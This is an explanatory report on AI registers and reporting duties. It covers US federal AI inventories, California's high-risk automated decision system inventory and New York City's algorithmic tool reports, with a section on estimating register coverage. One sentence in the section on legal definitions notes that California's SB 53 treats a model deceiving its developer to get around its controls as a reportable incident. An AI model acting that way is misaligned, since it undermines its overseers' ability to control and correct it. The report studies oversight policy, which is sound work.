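# What mandatory AI registers and reporting duties have caught

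## What are AI registers and reporting duties, and what counts as a catch?

An AI register is a list of AI systems or algorithms that an organisation or authority keeps under a rule, whether or not the public can see it. A reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell an authority about a system, a test result or an incident. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened two of the first municipal registers in 2020, and *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena, 2024) counted 75 active online repositories of government algorithms worldwide. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 governments used AI, but only three had a mandatory register and ten had a voluntary one.

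Registers are much older than AI. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) points out that company registration works partly by naming an agent who can be served with legal papers, so that people can sue the company. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps lists of food facilities, drugs and medical devices, and EU law makes chemical suppliers register any substance they make or import above one tonne a year. The hope is that AI registers will similarly tell authorities which systems exist and who is responsible for them, so that authorities can ask questions about them.

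### Four instruments

The simplest instrument is the inventory, a register in which an organisation lists its own systems. US federal agencies fill in a questionnaire about each of their AI uses, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, publishes the combined file. The file grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025, according to *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026).

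A notification gives a regulator information without requiring the regulator to approve anything. European rules for firms that trade by algorithm work this way, and the register that McKernon and colleagues propose for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) would too. Developers would report a model's size, training compute and test results before deployment, but would not need a licence.

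In China, a company must file a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China, under a procedure known as *beian*, and have the filing accepted before opening the chatbot to the public. This gives the authority more power than a notification does, but it also makes the results harder for outsiders to interpret, because a list of accepted filings leaves out the ones the authority rejected.

All three of these duties apply because a system exists, whereas an incident report is due only after something has gone wrong. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must report a "serious incident" within 15 days, 10 if someone has died, or two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate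 authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

### From definition to sanction

Every AI register or reporting duty depends on the same steps. Lawmakers define what the duty covers. An organisation decides whether its system is covered and, if so, submits an entry or a report. Someone checks the submission, and someone with the power to act reads it. Organisations that do not comply face a penalty.

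A system or event outside the legal definition doesn't have to be registered or reported, however important it is. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU's incident law with California's SB 53. The EU definition rests mainly on harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Such an incident could therefore be reportable in California but not in the EU if nobody was hurt. Many jurisdictions have no definition at all. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists 105 records on serious-incident reporting, of which 78 are confirmed absences of a rule.

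The next step is self-classification, in which the organisation with the most to lose from a heavy duty decides whether the duty applies. Federal agencies can decide that a use which OMB's rules presume to be "high-impact" is not. The official who does so must notify the agency's own Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer in writing, according to *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the government's personnel office (OPM). Das and colleagues traced 272 uses that agencies had labelled as affecting rights or safety in 2024, and found that 44 had left the top category a year later, so the questions about impact assessments, monitoring and appeals no longer applied to them. When this step fails, the system may still be on the list, but in a category with almost no requirements.

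People fail to submit required reports for mundane reasons as well as self-interested ones. Medicine has studied this for longer than AI governance has. *Legionnaires' disease* (Jacquinet, Denis and colleagues, 2015) describes how doctors fail to report diseases as the law requires because they don't know which diseases are on the list, think a colleague will do it, or have no time. In a French survey, 16% of the doctors who knew about the duty refused to report. AI companies have a further motive, since a report may expose trade secrets. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on incident reports for AI agents, offers European aviation as a counterexample, where the law combines compulsory reporting with non-punitive treatment of the people who report. An empty return is also ambiguous. California's state agencies reported no high-risk systems one year and six the next, and the numbers alone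 don't show which return was better.

Verification means checking a filing against evidence that the filer did not supply or choose. The US programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins does this with inspections and with background checks on key staff. Without verification, a register records only what organisations were willing to report. Dutch state auditors could test their government's public register only because they asked the ministries directly.

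Even a true and verified entry changes nothing if none of its readers can order a change. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how EU authorities that find a breach of the AI Act can demand corrective action, restrict a system's access to the market or have it withdrawn. It also points out that providers must investigate serious incidents, but no specific provision requires them to report what they find. An authority may therefore lack the findings that would lead it to use its powers.

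Penalties give companies a reason to report. EU data protection law is the usual model, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach, a named authority and fines for failing to notify. McKernon and colleagues would fine developers a share of annual turnover, but they put more weight on forbidding other companies to use unregistered models. The ban seems the better idea, because it gives every customer a reason to check the register, whereas a fine depends on a regulator first discovering the undeclared model.

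### Four kinds of catch

A catch is a system, failure or breach that an authority or the public learned about because of a register or reporting duty. There are four kinds of catch, and some are more valuable than others.

One kind of catch is the discovery of an unknown system, such as software that an agency uses to score benefit claims without anyone outside the agency knowing. Another is a fault in a known system, such as a high error rate for one group of applicants. Government registers are poorly designed for finding faults. Of the instruments that Das and Guha compared, two had a field for risks, two had a field for external evaluation, and only the US inventory had a field for appeals.

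Regulators can also catch a breach of the reporting rule itself, such as a missing entry, a late report or a blank where the law required an answer. These breaches are the easiest to find because the evidence is in the register itself. Das and colleagues found one by comparing just two releases of the federal inventory. In 2024, the Department of Veterans Affairs answered the question about personally identifiable information for nearly all of its AI uses. In 2025, it left that question blank for all 159 entries they compared. The blanks are a failure to report, but they are not evidence that any of the 159 systems mishandles personal data.

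The last kind is a correction or withdrawal that followed from a disclosure. In April 2026 federal agencies reached a deadline to put safeguards on their high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that the Department of Labor had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements, and that Veterans Affairs had moved four uses back to pre-deployment or into retirement. These changes owe more to the safeguards rule and its deadline than to the inventory, which let outsiders see them.

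Dates and causes matter because a discovery counts as a catch only if the authority would not have learned of it without the duty. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied a similar question using reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that detection did not rely on the obvious monitors (investors, auditors and the securities regulator), and that employees, the media and industry regulators uncovered many of the frauds. A count of frauds in official files would not have shown who detected them.

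Suppose a newspaper describes a failure on Monday and the developer's incident report arrives on Wednesday. The report doesn't count as a discovery, but the duty deserves credit for any logs or numbers in it that the newspaper didn't have. If the report came first but the victims were about to complain anyway, the authority learned of the failure only a few days sooner because of the duty. Attribution also doesn't measure the problems that nobody found. For corporate fraud, *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023) estimates that only a third of cases come to light in normal times.

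### Deterrence

A duty may also work by deterrence, without producing any entries. An agency that would have to list a badly tested model may fix it first or abandon it. This effect is hard to observe because a register doesn't show whether a missing system was never launched or was launched but not declared.

A shorter list of high-impact AI uses doesn't settle whether a register has caught anything. The count falls when an agency discontinues such uses, as the Department of Labor did, but also when it relabels them. The Department of Energy changed two Microsoft Copilot tools from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them from the safeguards. Missing entries are also hard to interpret. Das and colleagues could match only 1,332 of the 2,133 federal entries from 2024 to an entry in 2025, and they didn't treat the rest as discontinued because an agency may have renamed, merged, split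 or moved a use.

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution reporting. Since 1986, large US factories have had to publish their releases of certain chemicals, and reported releases have since fallen by more than 45%. In *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, Stavins and Miller examined how much of such a fall was real. A plant has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a threshold amount, so a plant that drops just below the threshold disappears from the data while still polluting. Researchers can detect this in Massachusetts because the state also collects figures on chemical use and invites plants to explain why they stopped reporting. Up to 40% of the apparent decline there may come from plants dropping below the threshold.

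Some of the effect looks real. Plants in states that also required pollution-prevention plans and progress reports cut their releases by 30% more than plants elsewhere. Comparing organisations under a duty with similar ones outside it is almost the only way to detect deterrence, and even this comparison relied on release figures that the plants reported themselves.

However, a reporting duty can reduce the number of known faults unless the law also requires testing. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models a firm that can choose how hard to look for dangers in its own product. The firm looks harder if it may keep bad news to itself, because having to disclose whatever it finds gives it a reason not to test.

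### Estimating coverage from two lists

Coverage is the share of systems that should be on a register that are actually on it. Nobody has a full list of the systems that should be registered, so coverage has to be estimated. The usual method comes from ecology, where biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and count how many marked ones are in the next catch.

Take an invented case. A government register holds 60 systems. Researchers who have not looked at the register search contracts and court records and find 40 systems, of which 12 turn out to be on the register too. So the register contains 12 of the 40 systems that the search turned up, or 30%. If those 40 are a fair sample, the register contains 30% of all systems, and since it holds 60, the total must be 200. As a formula:

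estimated total = (number on list one × number on list two) / number on both = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The two lists together name 88 different systems (60 + 40 − 12), which leaves an estimated 112 that neither has found.

The method has a respectable record. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) applied it to deaths at work in Norway, which employers must report to the labour inspectorate. For 2000–2003, the inspectorate had 171 deaths, the national mortality register had 141, and 98 were on both, which gives an estimated total of 246. Linking four registers also produced a count of 246, so the inspectorate had recorded 70% of the deaths found, even in a rich country with a clear legal duty to report. That percentage is probably slightly too high, because 58 of the deaths were on only one of the four registers, which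 suggests that a few more were on none.

The calculation holds only under conditions that *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* (2020) sets out. The population must not change between the two counts. Neither list may contain duplicates or entries that do not belong there. Whoever compares the lists must recognise every match. Being on one list must not affect the chance of being on the other, and the chances of inclusion must not be correlated across the two lists.

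For AI systems the last condition is the weak one. A facial recognition system that has been in the news is likelier than an obscure scheduling tool to be on the register, and likelier to turn up in a search. Prominent systems then swell the overlap, and a large overlap makes the register look nearly complete. Suppose that the 200 systems of the example are really 280, of which 40 are prominent and 240 obscure:

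| | All systems | On the register | Found by the search | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 40 | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Obscure | 240 | 40 | 24 | 4 |
| Together | 280 | 60 | 40 | 12 |

The bottom row has the same 60, 40 and 12 as before, so the formula still gives 200 systems and 30% coverage. True coverage is 60 out of 280, or 21%. The formula is correct for each group separately (20 × 16 / 8 = 40, and 40 × 24 / 4 = 240), but it fails when the two groups are pooled because their systems have different chances of discovery. The same bias occurs in epidemiology because doctors report severe cases of a disease more often, according to *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey*.

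Other errors make coverage look worse than it is. A journalist who deliberately hunts for undeclared systems will find few that are on the register. Missed matches have the same effect, and they are always a risk when two lists give the same software different names. Das and Guha found 120 systems on France's national register, 80 French ones in a European repository called Public Sector Tech Watch, and 17 on both. The formula would give an estimated total of 565 systems and coverage of 21%, but Das and Guha warn that an unmatched record doesn't prove a system is missing from the other list, and that two lists may differ because they were designed to cover different things.

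An investigator needs a third list to tell whether two lists depend on each other, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three. AI registers are some way from that standard, because Das and Guha could compare a national register with at least one transnational list in only seven countries.

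## What have US federal agencies' AI inventories shown?

The federal inventory began in December 2020, when President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, requiring agencies to list their current and planned uses of AI that were unclassified and non-sensitive. Two years later Congress wrote the requirement into law in the Advancing American AI Act, which also makes agencies share their lists with one another and the public. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), traces the rules from there to *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The memorandum, M-25-21, replaced a Biden-era one and kept the inventory. The statutory requirement runs only through 2027. OMB's guidance has no end date, but OMB can rewrite it without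 Congress.

### Who must list what

Every agency outside the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must list its AI uses at least once a year, send the list to OMB and post a public version. Each entry describes a "use case", a specific scenario in which the agency uses AI, so a single product can account for many entries. Agencies have to include pilots, systems still in development and software that a contractor built for them. When an agency drops a use, it must list it once more, marked as retired. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) instructs agencies to err on the side of including uses they are unsure about.

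No agency has to list its national security systems in its AI inventory. Basic and applied research is also exempt, unless it aims to produce a tool for the agency or the AI already influences decisions about individuals. For 20 common office tasks, such as transcribing meetings, drafting documents and writing code, an agency only has to certify that it uses AI, unless the use is high-impact. Agencies may also leave an entry out of the public version where the law allows, for instance under the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, but not to hide inefficiency, a violation of law or an embarrassment.

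Some of the most consequential uses fall outside these rules. The public learned from The Wall Street Journal, not from an inventory, that the Defense Department had reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude in the attack on Venezuela that captured Nicolás Maduro. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) mentions that report and notes that the inventories also don't account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort the administration launched in 2025.

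### What the high-impact label triggers

An AI use is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The agency must test such a system before deployment and write an impact assessment, which someone not involved in the development must review. It must also monitor the system, train the people who operate it, arrange human oversight, and give affected people a chance to appeal where appropriate. Existing uses needed these safeguards by April 3, 2026. The Defense Department must follow them too, but it publishes no inventory that outsiders could use to check whether it does.

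The safeguards have two exceptions. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt, and an agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

A third route is to decide that the high-impact label doesn't apply. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* found 110 entries in the category "presumed high-impact but determined not". Many of the agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called this definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, pointed out that AI usually informs a human, which makes it hard to say whether the AI is the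 principal basis. An official who reads a risk score alongside a case file can nearly always say that the score was one factor among several. Under M-25-21, human oversight alone doesn't take a use out of the high-impact category, but the agency still judges how much weight the output carries.

The old test was broader, since it covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Like Das and colleagues, Brookings looked for uses that had lost the top label between 2024 and 2025. It counted 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of them, the agency cited the principal-basis test as the reason. Eight other uses gained the label. But agencies were already shrinking the category before the wording changed. According to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) first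 classified 33% of its 2024 uses as affecting safety or rights, but the share fell to about 20% after it downgraded several immigration tools.

### What the auditors found

The first audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty of them reported about 1,200 uses for fiscal year 2022, of which only about 200 were in operation. Five agencies gave complete information for every use. The other 15 submitted inventories with gaps or errors, such as a missing life-cycle stage. Two agencies listed systems they later decided were not AI. DHS submitted its 2023 inventory to show that it had fixed the problem, but GAO found that gaps remained.

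These results are old, and agencies have been through three more inventory rounds since. GAO compared the entries with the federal instructions, which works well for finding blank fields but can't find systems that an agency left out. Newer inventories share this limit.

GAO did find an omitted system when it looked closely at a single agency, the Small Business Administration (SBA). GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May 2026, reports that SBA published no inventory for any year from 2021 to 2024. SBA had adopted a machine-learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programmes. For the first three years, officials believed they had nothing to report because they had not asked about AI outside the office of the Chief Information Officer. California's empty return could have missed systems in the same way.

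In 2024 SBA asked across the agency for AI uses and compiled an internal list of 21. It announced on its website that it would publish an inventory by December, but it didn't. Officials could not tell GAO why, or whether the agency had sent the list to OMB, because the responsible staff had left and nobody had documented the decisions. SBA paused all its AI in March 2025. It posted its first inventory on March 12, 2026, about six weeks after OMB's deadline. The inventory listed seven uses, all at an early stage.

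The 21 uses on the internal list may never appear in public. OMB's 2025 instructions define a retired use as one the agency reported in the previous year's inventory. Under a literal reading, an agency that published nothing that year has no retired uses to report.

Anyone could see that SBA's inventory was missing, but GAO got the internal list by asking for it. The reporting duty helped by giving GAO a rule to audit against. SBA accepted GAO's recommendation to write procedures and assign responsibility for the inventory. The House of Representatives has passed the *SBA Artificial Intelligence Utilization Act of 2026*, which would require SBA to report on its use of AI.

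### How much of the growth is new use?

OMB's consolidated file for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses. Of these, 445 are high-impact, including 215 at Veterans Affairs. The total grew 69% from 2024, based on the later count of 2,133 in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gave the growth as 105% because it used an early 2024 count of 1,757.

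NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the increase. Its reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much. NASA had started to list research and development uses that it had previously left out. The Department of Energy's reported uses rose from 79 to 340. Officials at both agencies told GAO that their totals had fallen in 2024 because new guidance had clarified the definition of research.

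| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reporting agencies | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| Without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |
| Without NASA and Energy | 2,036 | 2,846 | 40% |

The 40% is a better starting point than the 69%, although it probably still reflects better reporting as well as new systems. Nine agencies reported uses for the first time in 2025, and some of those uses may be years old. Counting rules can also lower the total. DHS (2024) said it merged very similar uses "to avoid flooding the inventory", so two entries for monitoring computer networks became one.

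Some of the growth is certainly real. At the 11 agencies that GAO studied, generative AI uses rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. The 2025 count leaves out much of the later use, because routine office use now goes on the separate certified list. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. An agency could do that without adding to the 3,611 entries.

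The 3,611 entries include systems that are not in operation. About 9% of the entries are retired, and nearly 60% of the entries that give a stage are pilots or still in development.

### Mobile Fortify

DHS published its 2025 inventory in late January 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 35 high-impact uses in law enforcement and found that the total for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had nearly doubled in a year. One of ICE's entries was Mobile Fortify, a phone app that agents use to photograph a person's face and search government databases for a match.

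The public learned of the app from the press, not the inventory. A coalition letter published by the privacy organisation EPIC (2025) recounts that the news site 404 Media revealed it in June 2025 from leaked emails. The letter objected that ICE was treating a match as a definitive determination of immigration status. When reporters asked about the technology, DHS said it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

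The inventory entry also named the Japanese company NEC as the supplier, which Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* describes as the first official confirmation. NEC supplies Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the DHS agency that owns and operates the face-matching models, and ICE uses them through CBP. According to the copy of the entry in DHS AI Explorer's *US Department of Homeland Security*, an online viewer for the inventory, the app began operating on May 20, 2025, about five weeks before the leak.

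The entry's disclosures about testing matter more than the supplier's name. Members of Congress had asked ICE whether and how it had tested the app. According to MeriTalk, ICE wrote in the inventory that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the underlying models. It marked both pre-deployment testing and the impact assessment as "in-progress", although agents had been using the app for eight months. FedScoop noted that ICE had also not yet identified the app's potential impacts. None of this broke the April deadline, which was two months away. It still counts as a catch, because ICE disclosed a fault in a known system in response to a question on the inventory form.

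The form has no questions about how many people a system affects or how often it is wrong. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) used other federal records to establish the scale of the databases behind the app.

In January, DHS's AI inventory listed an ICE live translation tool as not yet deployed. The revised inventory that DHS posted in July 2026 listed the same tool as deployed since June 2025. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who pointed out that a high-impact tool used in immigration interviews had run for a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed. The public learned this from the register only because DHS corrected its own entry.

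### What stopped at the April deadline

The high-impact rules have had some effect on which systems agencies run. Besides the changes at Labor and Veterans Affairs, FedScoop found that the State Department had retired one high-impact pilot, and NASA said it had removed uses that did not meet the requirements. The Environmental Protection Agency kept a records management system but relabeled it as not high-impact.

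Waivers have hardly mattered so far. FedScoop describes only one, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The Department of Energy waived the tool's independent review, which was not compulsory because the department had classified the tool as not high-impact. Agencies must justify and publish waivers, so they have little reason to seek one when they can relabel the use or call it a pilot.

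M-25-21 has no procedure for extending the deadline, but some agencies took longer anyway. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required information on safeguards. Shortly after the April 3 deadline, five departments had posted no update: Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation. The memorandum requires agencies to switch off their own non-compliant systems, so enforcement is left largely to the agency that missed the deadline.

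DHS posted its update three months late. It had filled in most of the missing safeguard information and retired four uses. The most significant was ICE's "Hurricane Score", which since February 2019 had rated people from one to five on how likely they were to evade immigration authorities while their cases were pending. ICE also retired an AI résumé-screening tool that it had introduced only in January. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's questions, so it is unclear whether ICE retired either tool because of the safeguards rule.

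Other changes in the July file removed information. ICE moved a licence-plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status and erased its safeguard answers, all of which had read "in-progress". CBP downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard answers it had written. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) made the one change in the opposite direction, raising a screening tool to high-impact.

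DHS also deleted the entry for AskTSA, an assistant that had helped staff sort and summarise travellers' questions since December 2024. OMB lets agencies remove a use that no longer meets the criteria for inclusion, but a use that has ended should stay on the list as retired for another year. DHS gave no justification for the deletion, and the July file does not show that AskTSA was ever listed.

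## Why did California report no high-risk systems one year and six the next?

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2023, requires the state's Department of Technology to compile a "comprehensive inventory" of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose. The department reported none for 2024 and six in use for 2025. Agencies had been running some of the six for years, so most of the change was in what they declared. The legal test stayed the same but the department changed how it collected agencies' answers, so comparing the two years comes close to an experiment on the collection method.

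### The definition

The law defines an automated decision system as a computational process that produces a simplified output, such as a score, a classification or a recommendation. The process may use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. The output must assist or replace human discretion and materially affect people. Spam filters, firewalls, calculators and databases don't count. A system is high-risk if it is used in decisions with "a legal or similarly significant effect", including those about access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice.

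This is a wider test than the federal "principal basis" one, because the output only has to assist the person deciding.

The California Legislature's *2024 California Code* (2024) contains a new definition of "artificial intelligence" that took effect between the rounds, in January 2025. This change can hardly explain the new entries, because the original wording already covered ordinary statistical models. The law sets no penalty for an agency that fails to declare a system.

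### How the state arrived at zero

For the first round, the California Department of Technology emailed instructions to 204 agencies and sent weekly reminders until the August 30, 2024 deadline. Of those agencies, 198 (97%) replied, and none declared a high-risk system, according to the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025).

Two researchers, Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, then requested the underlying data. They received a single spreadsheet with a column headed "Is ADS used" that had "no" beside each agency. They wrote in a CalMatters commentary, *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use* (2026), that they saw no evidence of further inquiry by the department.

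Two of the "no" answers were hard to believe. One came from the corrections department, which uses COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores people in prison based on their interview answers. Critics have long accused COMPAS of racial bias. State regulations require the department to use it, so anyone could have refuted the department's answer by reading them.

The other doubtful answer came from the Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), the department hired a fraud consultant in December 2020 to review nearly 10 million claims. The consultant flagged 1.1 million, and the department stopped payment on all of them without warning. It later confirmed that 600,000 were legitimate, but those workers had gone several weeks without benefits. Some press accounts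 wrongly give 600,000 as the number of paused claims. CalMatters (2025) identified the fraud-scoring tools as a Thomson Reuters product. The department refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used them, saying the information could help criminals.

The employment department had read a reporting duty narrowly before. During the pandemic, the legislature ordered it to report how many claimants it had found ineligible. It reported 705,000 denials up to June 2021, but over the same period it disqualified 3.4 million claims under a single procedural rule. When the Legislative Analyst's Office asked about the gap, the department said it had not counted people who failed only the procedural rules.

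Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that interpreting the law was up to the agencies. "I only know what they report back up to us," he said. He could not fully explain why, if the state had no high-stakes algorithms, legislative staff had estimated that assessing them would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

### The second round

The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* reports that the department surveyed 182 agencies for 2025, fewer than before, partly because the California State University now answered once for all its campuses. The department received 175 responses and excused the other seven agencies. Four were covered by another agency's response, one no longer existed, and two fell outside the law.

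Staff first checked that each survey declaring a high-risk system was complete. They then met with the agencies to ask follow-up questions based on the wording of the law. They asked whether the automated features were switched on, whether the system materially affected people and in what area of life, and whether the output was simple and used for an immediate decision or was one part of a fuller review. An agency that concluded it had declared a system by mistake could amend its survey, and one that had forgotten a system could add it after the deadline.

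Four agencies ended up on the inventory, with eight systems:

| System | Agency | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Scores prisoners' needs to plan their rehabilitation | In use |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Predicts a felony arrest within three years of release | In use |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Recommends sanctions for parole violations, and whether to end parole | In use |
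| Proctorio | California State University | Flags possible cheating in remote exams | In use |
| Turnitin AI writing detection | California State University | Estimates the likelihood that AI wrote a student's work | In use |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment Development | Sorts unemployment claims by fraud risk | In use |
| Cannabis Product Image Analyzer | Cannabis Control | Checks packaging for designs that appeal to children | In development |
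| Customised GPT | California State University | Screens job applicants for minimum qualifications | Discontinued |

Six other agencies withdrew seven systems they had initially declared. Most of these withdrawals look right. One system was a cybersecurity monitor, and another was a security camera product whose automated features the California Science Center had disabled. But the Department of Rehabilitation withdrew "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling," saying the system only compiled data, and its published rationale is too short for an outsider to check.

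### What the interviews could find

In June 2026, CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* reported that the department attributed the higher count to a more thorough evaluation of the responses, which included meeting agencies and questioning them.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the department describes interviews only with the ten agencies that had declared a high-risk system, not with the 165 that answered no. The interviews could have turned up a second system at an agency that had declared one, but they mainly served to remove wrong entries. The review removed seven of the 15 declared systems. An agency that wrongly answered no, as the corrections department had in 2024, would again not have been questioned.

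So most of the increase must have come before the interviews, when agencies filled in the survey, or from late additions, which the department doesn't count separately. Agencies may have answered more carefully because they expected questions, in which case the new procedure contributed to the increase. Publicity seems at least as likely a cause. In May 2025 CalMatters named the corrections and employment departments as the obvious omissions, and four of the six systems in use belong to those two departments. Because there have been only two rounds, and the press coverage came between them, nobody can separate the two effects.

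The department could have checked the "no" answers it received with little effort by interviewing a random sample of the 165 agencies. It could also have searched state contracts for vendors such as Thomson Reuters. Porat objected, correctly, that a contract doesn't show whether or how an agency uses a product, but his staff could have used the contracts to decide which agencies to question.

### What the entries added

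COMPAS was already known. The unemployment tool is a modest discovery, because the department confirmed in an official document what it had refused to tell a reporter a year earlier. The two systems not in use are stronger candidates, because critics of the first report had not mentioned either one.

According to the corrections department's entry, people with the highest score on the California Static Risk Assessment can't join its community reentry programmes and face stricter parole supervision. The department can't change an automated score, and anyone who wants to appeal must go to the county that reported their criminal history. When asked about bias audits, the employment department said it would analyse any bias it detected. It gave no test results, but the California Department of Technology still concluded that the employment department "has measures in place" to reduce the risks.

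### What stayed off the list

Copeland and Glaberson named two systems that were still missing in the second round. One is the Uniformity Assessment System, which they say has led to cuts in home care for disabled people. The other is a model that scores people on Medi-Cal, the state's health coverage for low-income people, for their "risk" and underuse of services. The Departments of Social Services and Health Care Services, which run these programmes, both had to answer the survey, but neither is among the ten agencies that declared a system. They may have had a legal argument for leaving the systems out, but the state publishes a rationale only when an agency withdraws an entry, and an agency that never declares a system doesn't have to give one.

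Tax systems are missing because of how the department read the law. It noted in its report that the six areas named in the definition don't include "tax-related" systems. But the law introduces those areas with the word "including", so they look like examples. The department also accepted entries on unemployment insurance and cannabis packaging under categories that the agencies had supplied, so it is hard to see why it should treat software that picks people for a tax audit differently.

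CalMatters also noticed that the inventory left out the state's generative AI pilots. These include a tool to help businesses file taxes, another for employees who work on homelessness, and Poppy, an assistant for state workers that drafts documents and researches policy. The California State University's contract for ChatGPT was missing too. The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that agencies must declare generative AI that meets the high-risk definition, and that they should ask their own lawyers what the definition means. A drafting assistant may well fall outside it. Newsom had ordered a separate inventory of high-risk generative AI in 2023, but the department refused to give CalMatters a copy, citing security.

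The law exempts the courts, the legislature and the University of California. It also doesn't cover cities, counties or school districts, although local police use AI and teachers grade papers with it.

The annual reports are due to end in 2029. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *Department of Technology* (2026) describes a bill that would have extended them to 2032. Legislators replaced the bill's contents with rules on internet-connected cars before it became law in June 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 719* (2026).

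### New York City's list

New York City has collected similar reports for longer. Local Law 35 of 2021, which is separate from the city's law on hiring tools, requires city agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. A tool counts if it analyses data with AI or similar methods, helps make or carry out policy decisions, and materially affects the public's rights, benefits, safety or access to services. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools for 2025, up from 31 in 2022. Of the 58 agencies that took part, 39 reported none.

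The city's entries can be informative. The child welfare agency, for example, explains that since May 2018 it has used a model to rank open investigations by the likelihood of severe harm to a child. The agency uses the ranking to choose which of its roughly 50,000 investigations a year get an extra review, because it has capacity for only about 3,000.

New York City's checks are as weak as California's. At a City Council hearing in October 2024, Alex Foard of the technology office said the city had had 100% compliance for four years, referring to agencies' filings (citymeetings.nyc, 2024). *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (citymeetings.nyc, 2024) includes his explanation that agencies decide which tools to report and certify that they have complied, "and so we accept that certification". Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked about AI for finding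 defects in building facades, which the State Comptroller had linked to the Department of Buildings in a 2023 audit. The department had reported no tools. Foard could not explain the omission but agreed to look into it. The department again reported no tools for 2025.

Earlier reports gave both the number of tools that agencies identified and the number they reported. The city dropped the first figure when Local Law 35 replaced an older executive order, so readers can no longer see how many tools the agencies considered and left out.

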